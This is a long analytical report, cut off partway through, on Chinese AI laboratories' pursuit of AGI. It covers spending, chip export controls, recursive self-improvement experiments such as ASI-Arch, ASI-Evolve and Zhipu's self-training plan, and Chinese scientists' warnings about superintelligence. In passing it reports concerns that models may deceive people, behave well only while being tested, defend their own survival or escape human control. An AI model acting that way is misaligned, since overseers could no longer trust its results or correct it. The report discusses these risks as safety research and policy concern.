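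In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure, and it had spent 190 billion by mid-2026, according to 叶 (2026) in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*. TechNode (2026) reported in *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* that capital spending in the June quarter rose 75% from a year earlier while profit fell 76%. Alibaba was evidently willing to accept lower profits for a while.

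But Alibaba does not need AGI to get its money back. Wu expects investments in computing to pay for themselves within three years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Cloud revenue grew 53% in the September quarter, and the cloud business was profitable. Alibaba's laboratory and AI applications, by contrast, lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Alibaba attributed that loss partly to the cost of running its Qwen app for consumers, which weakens it as evidence of a long-term research goal.

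Alibaba has also had trouble keeping senior AI staff. Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen language models, left in 2026, and 叶 reports that Alibaba announced his successor, Liu Dayiheng, about half a year later. The company still plans much larger models, and 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作* gives a target of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters for future versions of Qwen.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

There is less evidence about the three start-ups. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said that the company was doing AGI-related research on superintelligence and "superalignment", which means keeping AI far more capable than people under human control. He also said that Zhipu aimed to lead the world. Research on superalignment would be good evidence that the company is sincere, because few customers will pay today for protection against AI that does not yet exist. But Tang's remark alone does not show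 how many people work on superalignment or what they have found.

Zhipu also has close links to the state. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was a co-chair when the Bank of China launched its trillion-yuan AI programme, and several state-led funds invested in the company in March 2025. These links give Zhipu reasons to use the language of national ambition, whatever its founders believe.

Of the three start-ups' leaders, Yang Zhilin made the most sweeping statement about AGI and Yan Junjie the most cautious. The comparison to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of 1934 and 1935, suggests a long struggle rather than a breakthrough in the next year or two.

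Moonshot and MiniMax are known for getting strong results from limited computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Moonshot trains a model to work with 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. This could help a company short of chips get closer to AGI, but it would be just as useful for selling a cheap chatbot.

The start-ups' persistence may be better evidence that they are pursuing AGI. 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, backed away from building its own foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Liang predicted in 2024 that only two or three of DeepSeek's six rivals would survive. Moonshot and MiniMax could have saved a lot of money by adapting other companies' free models, but they kept training their own. They may have done so because they believed in AGI, or because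 they thought a company without its own model would have nothing distinctive to sell.

### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is easier to judge by its products. Brookings describes an AI phone that ByteDance made with the manufacturer ZTE, on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant can operate other apps. An assistant that can order dinner and book concert tickets in unfamiliar apps needs some of the general ability that an AGI would have. But it also gives ByteDance access to services that its competitors control, so the company would have enough reason to build one even if it were not pursuing AGI.

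Tencent has recruited for frontier AI work and invested in the field. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, according to a podcast host in Sozai's *Yao Shunyu*. Market reports cited by 刘 say Tencent put about 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds. In November 2026, Tencent published an article calling the AI revolution a matter of life or death. It warned that companies that failed to embrace AI would be overtaken, which a company can believe without expecting AGI.

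In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a discussion among leaders of Chinese model teams, one speaker says that demand for more capable AI differs between consumers and businesses. Most consumers use chatbots as better search engines and don't need a model that can reason about advanced algebra. Businesses will pay for intelligence, especially in programming, because it makes their staff more productive. A company with mainly consumer products therefore has less reason to fund the next advance than one that sells coding tools.

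### The AGI Bar

An "AGI" label on a Chinese product or event may mean only that the organisers think the term is fashionable. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* is mainly about "Way to AGI", a wiki with more than 2 million visitors, hosted on ByteDance's office software. She concludes that for its hobbyist readers "AGI" stands for "Western tech aura and a desire for quick money". She also describes a Shanghai bar called AGI, where people joke that it is "all about bubbles". ByteDance, Zhipu and the investment firm ZhenFund sent baskets of flowers for the opening.

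### Money and chips in late 2026

The American companies have far more money to spend. Alibaba's capital spending from April to September 2026 was 118 billion yuan, or about $17.6 billion. *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put Amazon's planned capital spending for the whole year at about $220 billion, so Alibaba was spending at roughly a sixth of Amazon's rate. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $520 billion combined.

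Bank forecasts do not show Alibaba catching up. 叶 quotes Citi's estimate that Alibaba's annual spending will reach 283 billion yuan in 2028, about a fifth of Amazon's figure for 2026. Wu aims for more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, up from perhaps 4 to 6 now, while Microsoft reportedly plans 38.

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips, and had never been money. He estimated that even the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing power as the world leaders for the same result, because weaker model design and training doubled the amount needed and less efficient use of data doubled it again. DeepSeek publicly acknowledged having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had access to more than 50,000 chips of a newer generation.

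Washington later relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, but Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, had shipped 560,000 AI chips by April 2026, and its next chip, due in early 2027, should have three times the computing power of the last. Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

In November 2026, the United States issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, a Beijing laboratory could train a model on chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any. The rule takes account of who uses the chips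 as well as where they are.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*'s *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), though Washington could still grant some licences. On 19 November, the day the American rule took effect, Alibaba's Wu told investors that new export controls on computing might force the company to reduce its long-term building targets and investment. 饶 reports that he expects cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the following year, down from 53% in the latest quarter.

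### How far behind are Chinese models?

Despite the shortage of chips, the best Chinese models are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared models that anyone can download with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. He calculated from scores compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

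The gap varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Neither figure includes models that American laboratories use internally but have not released, so the gap between the two countries' best systems is probably larger.

Some Chinese developers may also be using distillation, which means training their models on the answers of the stronger models they are trying to catch up with. Brookings notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. But Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because they also publish real innovations. To the extent that a laboratory depends on distillation, it can stay close to the leader but will find it hard to overtake.

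The chip rule could widen the gap by slowing releases, even if each new Chinese model is no further behind at release than before. Suppose Moonshot releases a model that is three months behind. If the next one takes six months, Moonshot's best model will be nine months behind just before the new release. If it takes a year, the gap will reach fifteen months. Other Chinese laboratories might release models in the meantime, but the rule would apply to them too.

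### Are these just practical businesses?

Many observers think most Chinese AI companies have little real interest in AGI. Brookings names Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that competes on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. In *Topology of "China AI"* (afraw), an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies says Liang is the only person in the industry they can think of who is truly committed to AGI. The interviewer suggests that other founders talk about AGI for prestige and government subsidies, and the engineer agrees.

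This is one engineer's opinion, and it may be too harsh on founders who rarely explain themselves in public, but it fits much of what the companies do. Of the actions described here, DeepSeek's early refusal to build applications is the hardest to explain without a belief in AGI. Alibaba's data centres, Moonshot's efficient models and Tencent's investments would also make sense for a company that expected AI to become very useful but fall short of AGI.

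The best reply comes from the same engineer, who said that Chinese and American founders are much alike because both are businesspeople looking for markets. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing just as Alibaba does. One of the investors who questioned Liang in May 2026 pointed out that Anthropic, whose leaders often talk about transformative AI, was building products for finance and law. American founders also benefit from talking about AGI, because it helps them recruit researchers and raise money. If Alibaba's cloud sales were proof that Wu is insincere, a similar charge would apply to most of Silicon Valley.

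American companies have nonetheless risked much more. By early 2025 Microsoft had invested $14 billion in OpenAI, while Alibaba's largest investment in a similar start-up was about $1 billion, in Moonshot. ChinaTalk's sceptic took such figures as a sign that Chinese investors did not believe in AGI, and doubted that Liang could raise the money he wanted. The 2026 funding rounds showed that he could. It is less clear whether the investors believe in AGI, because DeepSeek's new shareholders include a phone maker, an appliance company and a food-delivery group, all of which could use better AI in their products long before anyone builds AGI.

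## How do Chinese laboratories expect AI to improve itself?

Chinese scientists and companies describe two ways AI could improve itself. One is a software loop, in which AI writes code and runs experiments that lead to better AI. The other is a physical loop, in which AI predicts how the world will respond to an action, carries it out through a robot and learns from the result. Many prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need the physical loop. But the software loop has produced more results so far, and by late 2026 several Chinese laboratories were openly pursuing it.

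### The software loop

According to Qian, the software loop is now the main theory of how to reach AGI at the leading American laboratories. Suppose a company wants its models to handle long documents better. The loop would work like this:

1. A model reads earlier research and proposes a new design.
2. It writes the code and trains a small test model.
3. It compares the test model with existing ones and records what worked.
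4. The company builds the best ideas into its next large model.
5. The new model takes over the research and does it better than the old one.

Steps 1 to 3 alone are just automated research. *递归自我改进* (王零壹, 2026), a long Chinese review of the field, sets two conditions for recursive self-improvement. The change must last beyond the current task, and the improved system must take part in the next round of improvement. A model that finds a better answer by thinking longer meets neither condition, because the next user gets the same model as before.

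Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated system that builds its own successor in 2028. Sceptics reply that the messier parts of AI development, such as managing projects, will be harder to automate than programming.

Programming is a good place to start because a computer can check the answers, which is the reason Liang Wenfeng gave when DeepSeek bet on it. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told investors in August 2026 that checkable answers also make programming suitable for teaching models to break up long tasks, use tools and recover from their mistakes, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026).

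### The physical loop

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described the physical loop in an interview shortly before the company listed its shares. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The system chooses an action using a world model, which predicts how an environment will change. It then uses the result as a training signal to update its own model.

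A kitchen robot might use a world model to predict that a certain grip will hold a tomato without damaging it. If the tomato bursts, the system corrects its prediction before the robot picks up the next one. A world model tries out actions in a simulation of the scene, while a reasoning model would plan the same job as a series of steps in language.

Qian traces parts of this loop through the work of many Chinese researchers. BAAI predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026, as the industry moved from predicting the next word to predicting "the next state of the world". So far this looks premature, since the most striking advances of 2026 were in mathematics and programming and came from language models. ByteDance also considers world models one path to AGI.

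Zhang Bo, who directs Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began studying embodied AI in the 1980s. He expects AI to pass through three stages of interaction. First, language models interact with people, as when a chatbot answers questions about trains. Next, agents interact with a virtual world, as when one books a train ticket online. Finally, robots interact with the physical world, as one would by carrying luggage onto the train. Zhang objects to studying reasoning or perception separately from the body, because he thinks real intelligence appears only when a system can perceive, act and learn from the results.

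Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory also puts physical interaction last on his path to AGI, which depends on fusing generalist and specialist models (通专融合). A generalist model covers most subjects but may be unreliable in any one of them, while a specialist in, say, protein chemistry is useless outside that field. Zhou wants systems with both breadth and depth that would eventually learn by interacting physically with the world.

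Wu Yongming makes the clearest argument for the physical loop, which is that AI trained on human writing is limited to what people have already expressed. He thinks an AI working in the physical world could gather new data, build its own training systems and improve its own architecture, with every interaction serving as a small round of training. His argument is strong for knowledge of physical things but weaker for mathematics, because a model can go beyond human writing by generating new proofs and having a computer check them. His plan also includes the software loop, since redesigning an architecture involves programming.

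### What has anyone built?

Chinese companies have built many parts of a physical loop. Alibaba released RynnBrain, a model for controlling robots, and Ant Group released LingBot-VLA, which it called a step towards AGI. Local governments have paid for robot "boot camps", where hundreds of machines practise tasks, partly under remote human control. These camps produce data, but people still decide how to use it.

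*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by an academic team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes a scale for measuring robots' progress towards a full loop. It runs from L0, where no improvement lasts without human help, to L5, where an independent evaluator confirms that the robot is getting better at improving itself. The team includes researchers at Xiaomi and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but also at Google, Microsoft, Stanford and MIT, so interest in the physical loop is not limited to China.

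Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tried the scale on a simulated robot arm. A DeepSeek language model controlled the arm through nine simple tools, such as moving the gripper or measuring the scene. This model never changed. Instead, another language model rewrote the controller's instructions after each round of practice. Any number in the facts it added about the robot had to come from a measurement the robot had made. The system kept a rewrite only if it passed at least three more validation trials than the version it would replace and was no less safe.

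The results were mixed:

- In five separate runs, the improved instructions passed between 18 and 42 more of 99 unfamiliar trials than the original ones. This met the standard for L3, improvement that carries over to new tasks.
- The system also rewrote its method for writing instructions, which is the recursive part. One rewrite survived, but three runs per method were too few to show that it was better.
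- The system failed the safety standard for L5. All seven times that the arm touched the table on these trials, it was following improved instructions.

The collisions happened because part of one finger sat 12 mm below the fingertip position that the tools reported. When the agent lowered that position to 12 mm above the table, the finger hit the table. The agent could not detect this offset from anything it observed. Yang and Xu conclude that engineers should build limits such as a minimum fingertip height into the movement controls, where the agent cannot change them.

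Although the experiment was on the physical loop, most of the improvement came from the agent learning to fit more robot actions into each request to the language model, of which it had only 14 per trial. This was one small simulated system, and a robot that retrained its own world model might learn quite different things.

### No agreed path

Chinese laboratories have not settled on either loop. DeepSeek is interested in images and sound but shows no clear interest in robots. MiniMax has long emphasised multimodal models, while ByteDance and Tencent have invested more in world models. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao thinks embodied AI is crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. BIGAI wants its agents to learn human values as well as physics.

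Even Zhipu's leaders emphasise different self-improvement loops. Zhang Peng gave the best-known Chinese description of the physical loop, while Tang Jie has bet much of the company's money on the software loop.

### Shanghai's search for new architectures

The best-documented Chinese experiment in automated AI research comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII), a state-backed laboratory. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that designs new forms of linear attention. Linear attention reduces the computation needed for long texts by keeping a running summary of earlier words, as some layers of SpikingBrain do.

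ASI-Arch divides the research among several AI agents. One proposes a model design and writes the code, using the results of earlier experiments and about 150 notes from 100 papers by human researchers. Others train the design, fix errors and write up the lessons. The system rejects any design whose training error is more than 10% below the baseline, because such a good result probably means that the model has access to the words it is supposed to predict.

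Each surviving design gets a score:

Fitness = (L + B + J) / 3

*L* is the improvement in training error and *B* the improvement on benchmarks, both mapped to a scale from 0 to 1. *J* is a language model's rating of how novel, elegant and efficient the design is. Because the search relies partly on this rating, a design with 0.6 for *L*, 0.6 for *B* and 0.9 for *J* would score 0.70 and beat one with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, even though the second had better measured results.

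The system tested 1,773 designs in tiny models with about 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, an existing human design. The team tried about 150 of these in models with 340 million parameters, where 105 passed. It then trained the best five at 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with three human designs:

| Design | Average accuracy on 14 tests (%) | Training speed (tokens a second) | Reading speed (tokens a second) | Peak memory (GB) |
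|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 5,063 | 23,162 | 11.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 4,959 | 22,413 | 11.5 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 4,476 | 12,725 | 11.3 |
| Five ASI-Arch designs | 51.11 to 52.01 | 3,426 to 4,168 | 11,932 to 13,589 | 16.3 to 22.8 |

The best AI design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet. But all five are slower than DeltaNet and need more memory, which matters because efficiency is the main reason to use linear attention. DeltaNet could train on almost 30% more text in the time it takes to train a typical ASI-Arch design, which might narrow the gap. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a similar but fairer search, which gives less training text to designs that need more compute.

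The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones. Three-quarters of the first 1,773 designs also beat DeltaNet, so it cannot have been a very demanding baseline at that size.

Qian reports that the system found more than 100 architectures in two days. The team says the work took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $40,000 at $2 an hour. Finishing in two days would take over 400 GPUs running continuously, so the claim is plausible for a well-equipped laboratory, but GPU-hours measure the effort better than days do.

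ASI-Arch did not complete the software loop. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did most of the reasoning in the main search, and the discoveries did not improve either model. The number of successful designs also rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. Xu and colleagues present this as good news because more computing reliably produces more discoveries. In an intelligence explosion, each discovery would make the next one come sooner, so successful designs would accumulate faster and faster.

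### ASI-Evolve

In March 2026 much the same group extended the method beyond architectures. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) also let the system redesign a training algorithm and choose how to clean training data.

To improve the data, the system listed faults in samples of web text, such as duplicates and stray computer code, and wrote separate cleaning rules for each category. These rules cut 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.1% across 18 tests after training on the cleaned text, compared with 40.2% for the original text and 42.4% for the best of the other human-made collections. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, cleaning the text raised the model's score from 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.1%.

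The training algorithm was an alternative to GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. One of the new algorithms instead compares each answer with every other answer. The best score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 20% to 31.7%, or from 6 of the 30 problems to between 9 and 10. Two of the five algorithms that the team listed did no better than GRPO on this test.

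Xu and colleagues call their results a closed loop for "AI self-improvement". They improved three important ingredients of AI, but separately and in fairly small models. To close the loop, they would have to combine them in a model good enough to take over the research.

Both papers give identical scores for the five large architectures, but the 2025 paper says they were trained on 15 billion tokens and the 2026 paper says 100 billion. The smaller number is more likely. If the team measured its speed of about 4,000 tokens a second on a single chip of the same kind, training five models on 100 billion tokens each would take about 35,000 chip-hours, more than the entire project used.

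### What does 80% of the code mean?

MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of the new code saved to the company's shared records. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems by May, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic宣告「递归自我提升」时代到来，LLM如何实现自我进化？* (2026).

The two figures don't show that MiniMax was ahead, or even level. Committed code may include drafts that nobody uses, and neither percentage measures how much faster the research went. If programming took 40% of the time spent developing a model, and AI reduced that to nothing, the whole job would go about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. For comparison, 王零壹 reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with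 very little human involvement.

### Zhipu's "fully self-training" model

Zhipu has made the most explicit Chinese commitment to the software loop. In a July 2026 letter to staff, summarised in 每日经济新闻's *“巨浪已来”* (2026), Tang Jie announced a two-year plan to pursue AGI directly rather than short-term sales. One of the plan's four parts is "fully self-training" (完全自训练). AI systems would create new knowledge by competing with each other, and would rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox so that human engineers no longer limited the pace.

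The company gave a more exact definition in September, in a stock-exchange announcement described in 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. The next GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built, in a loop with three parts:

- Data: models generate training examples, check them and select the best.
- Environments: agents turn real work into practice tasks, attempt them, and write the programs that mark the answers.
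- Infrastructure: models improve the software that trains and runs them.

For example, an agent might find a fault in a hotel-booking site, fix it, and write a test that any future model must pass. If the test were bad, the next model would learn to pass it and might then write worse tests for its successor. Zhipu plans to have people inspect samples of the data, so the process will not be "fully" automatic.

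Zhipu expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion and to spend 60% of it on the next model, self-training and computing power. This is better evidence than Tang's letter, because investors can hold a listed company to its stated plans for their money. The 60% figure does not show how much will go to self-improvement, since it also covers chips to serve customers.

Tang announced the first result on 17 September. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reports that an agent based on GLM-5.3 had built the software for running a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It found bottlenecks, changed the low-level code and tested the results. In less than two weeks it tripled the amount of work the system could handle. Zhipu said the cost per token was now about the same as on mainstream Nvidia chips.

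The comparison with Nvidia is more impressive than the tripling, because the tripling is measured from the system's own starting point. This is useful engineering at a very large scale, but it reduced the smaller model's running costs without making it more intelligent. Cheaper models can do more research for the same money, which creates a weak feedback loop. Zhipu's team said the system could not yet design and train the next model by itself.

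Qian suggests that a shortage of chips helps explain China's interest in robots, because it gives Chinese laboratories a reason to prefer theories of AGI in which computing power matters less. But the shortage also gives them a reason to automate programming, because good software gets more out of weaker chips. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute has released AscendGYM, a test of how well AI can improve the small programs that run on Huawei's chips. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter that the test would help China "do its own form of RSI", or recursive self-improvement (Clark, in *Import AI 482*).

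### Did Chinese laboratories avoid the name?

Qian argued in 2026 that SII and MiniMax were trying to do recursive self-improvement without calling it that. SII presented its work as research on agents that would help meet the state's AI+ targets, and MiniMax said only that it was close to "infinite agent scaling". Qian did not think they were hiding anything, since automated programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI, and Chinese laboratories had little reason to use an American term.

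Chinese researchers did discuss the idea, though Qian was right about the label. She notes that SII described a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). The names ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve both include "ASI", the usual abbreviation for superintelligence. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that policymakers and investors were in the audience. A search for *zi jinhua* (自进化, "self-evolution") as well as the literal Chinese translation of the English term would have found much more discussion.

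By September the English term "recursive self-improvement" was also common. Thirty-five Chinese researchers published a five-level roadmap for AI that builds its own successors, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The researchers came from leading universities and technology companies, and their report was titled "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). In November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026).

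Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was less enthusiastic about self-improvement, calling it "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) quotes the remark in *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese opinion, and suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who sees self-improvement as ordinary engineering may well expect steady gains from it rather than an intelligence explosion.

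Chinese statements have become harder to use as evidence since early 2026. An analyst who looked only for the term could already miss real work when Qian was writing. Now that Zhipu has raised billions with the help of the term, an analyst could also mistake a faster way of running a model for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Which loop is faster?

The software loop can run much faster. ASI-Arch's first round used fewer than six chip-hours per experiment, so 400 chips running day and night could finish about 70 experiments an hour, and each failed experiment would waste only a little electricity.

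A robot learning from the physical world has to wait to see the results of its actions. If it is learning to water plants, it may need three weeks to find out whether the plants survived. A thousand robots could test a thousand watering schedules at once, but they would still wait three weeks. Robots also wear out, somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a mistake can injure a person. Simulators avoid most of these delays, but only for things their designers know how to simulate.

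Verification is a serious bottleneck for software too. In research that 王零壹 describes, it accounted for between 75% and 94% of the cost of self-improvement. If it accounts for 80%, an AI that produced ideas for free would cut the total cost by only a fifth. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and testing this is the hardest and slowest check because training the large model takes many chips and a long time.

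Qian expects the physical loop to take much longer to close, and says its Chinese proponents accept this. Their patience makes sense if AGI requires physical experience. If it doesn't, a laboratory that gets the software loop working first could use it to write better simulators and robot controllers, and so catch up in the physical loop too. Progress in robotics would speed up software research much less.

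## Which Chinese scientists warn about superintelligence?

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has made the fullest Chinese case against rushing to build superintelligence. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped found a series of international meetings on AI that escapes human control, and both have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The evidence about two laboratory heads is less direct. Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for dangerous abilities, and Huang Tiejun of BAAI has signed a list of things no AI should do.

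### Early discussion

Li Qingcheng of Nankai University, the Chinese translator of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, was more cautious than Kurzweil, whose book is largely hopeful about machines overtaking human intelligence. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (Wu, Wang and Pan, 2017) reports that Li did not trust Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the science-fiction rules that forbid a robot to harm people. He thought society would instead have to constrain the people who build robots. Wu Gansha, a former head of Intel's research centre in China, expected machines to surpass people eventually and called his essay on the subject *Race with the Machine: Win or Die*.

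In 2020, Fang Binxing, a network-security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In a 2021 paper, computer scientists at Peking University concluded that "the default result" of an intelligence explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic".

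### Zeng Yi: a mind that has no reason to protect people

In July 2023 Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. One of his reasons was that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought giving it such reasons might take decades. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, includes the quotation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of supportive statements.

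Zeng often compares people to ants. A builder who pours concrete over a nest has nothing against ants but ignores their interests, and a superintelligence might treat people the same way. Zeng adds that if people cannot treat other forms of life kindly, they have no grounds to expect kindness from a superintelligence. He therefore thinks the main obstacle to living with AI lies in humans. This argument is weaker than the one he also mentions about competition for resources, because a system that needed land or electricity for its own purposes might push people aside however well they had treated ants.

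On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* published a dialogue between Zeng and its commentator Peng Fei, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world watching superintelligence?"). China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) has excerpts in English. Zeng describes AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses and roughly human-level ability. He thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing. It would surpass people in every respect and develop its own consciousness, and people often could not understand what it thought or did.

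He fears that a highly capable system would magnify a small error in its goals. For example, engineers might ask an AI to reduce road deaths but forget to say that people should still be able to travel. A weak system would recommend lower speed limits, and the engineers would notice any bad suggestions, but a superintelligence might find a way to keep everyone at home.

Zeng thinks developers can deal with familiar problems such as leaks of private data by attacking their own models, repairing them and testing them again. Developers now teach models human values by having people rate the models' answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer. Zeng doubts this will work on a superintelligence. He doesn't explain in detail, but the likely reason is that people cannot sensibly rate plans they don't understand.

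His alternative is a system that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism for itself instead of following external rules. His laboratory's work on networks that infer what others believe could contribute to this. But Zeng also says nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be "superaltruistic" or "super-malevolent", and his proposal includes no way for an examiner to tell real altruism from a good imitation. The proposal also depends more on consciousness than his warning does, because a machine with no inner life could still pursue the wrong goal but might not be able to feel empathy.

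In the meantime, he wants an international institution to coordinate AI governance, and says that the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. He argues that one company or country could build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take cooperation. In April 2026 he told a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders that there was still no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

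Zeng has also done some of the preparatory work. Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose red lines that would bind the organisations and people behind advanced AI as well as the systems themselves. Li Qingcheng made the same point about robots. In February 2026 Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks. Most of its 21 contributors are also trying to build AGI as members of his brain-inspired AI laboratory.

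### Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zhou Bowen and Huang Tiejun

Yao, a theorist of computation, worries most about deception. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he warned in June 2025, according to MIRI. Deception matters more than most other faults because it can hide them. If a model can recognise a safety test and behave well until it is over, a good result is very weak evidence that the model is safe. Yao has endorsed compulsory safety checks before and after release, limits that other countries can verify, and systems that are safe by design.

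Zhang, a former president of Baidu, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and said it might have been best if people had never discovered uranium and radium. The comparison expresses regret more than it explains how AI could cause harm, and it fits misuse better than loss of control, since uranium has no goals. It may also make the problem look easier than it is, because inspectors can track uranium, which is heavy and hard to enrich, while anyone with enough storage can copy a model.

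Zhou Bowen's laboratory bases its work on what it calls the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should improve in step with capability. On a graph of safety against capability, a responsible developer would stay close to the diagonal. Under this principle, a developer whose capability gets ahead should hold it back or do more safety research. The principle is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit, so a developer can make any rising line slope at 45 degrees by choosing the scales.

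Huang's position has to be inferred from the statement he signed in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories warned that misuse and loss of control could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and that these risks would grow as AI approached or surpassed human intelligence.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Beijing statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. IDAIS publishes the signatories' names, and the list below is a selection of those from mainland China.

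| Meeting | Main requests | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | A third of AI research budgets for safety; the ability to shut down every copy of a dangerous system | Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | The same four; Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Fu Ying (a former diplomat), Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
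| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states; ways to verify safety claims | Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie (Zhipu), Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks by developers; red lines that outsiders can verify | Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Pan Xudong (Fudan) |
| London, April 2026 | Protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons | Yao, Zhang Yaqin |

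Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host. The list of signatories includes two of his researchers but not him.

The most specific demands are in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the five red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
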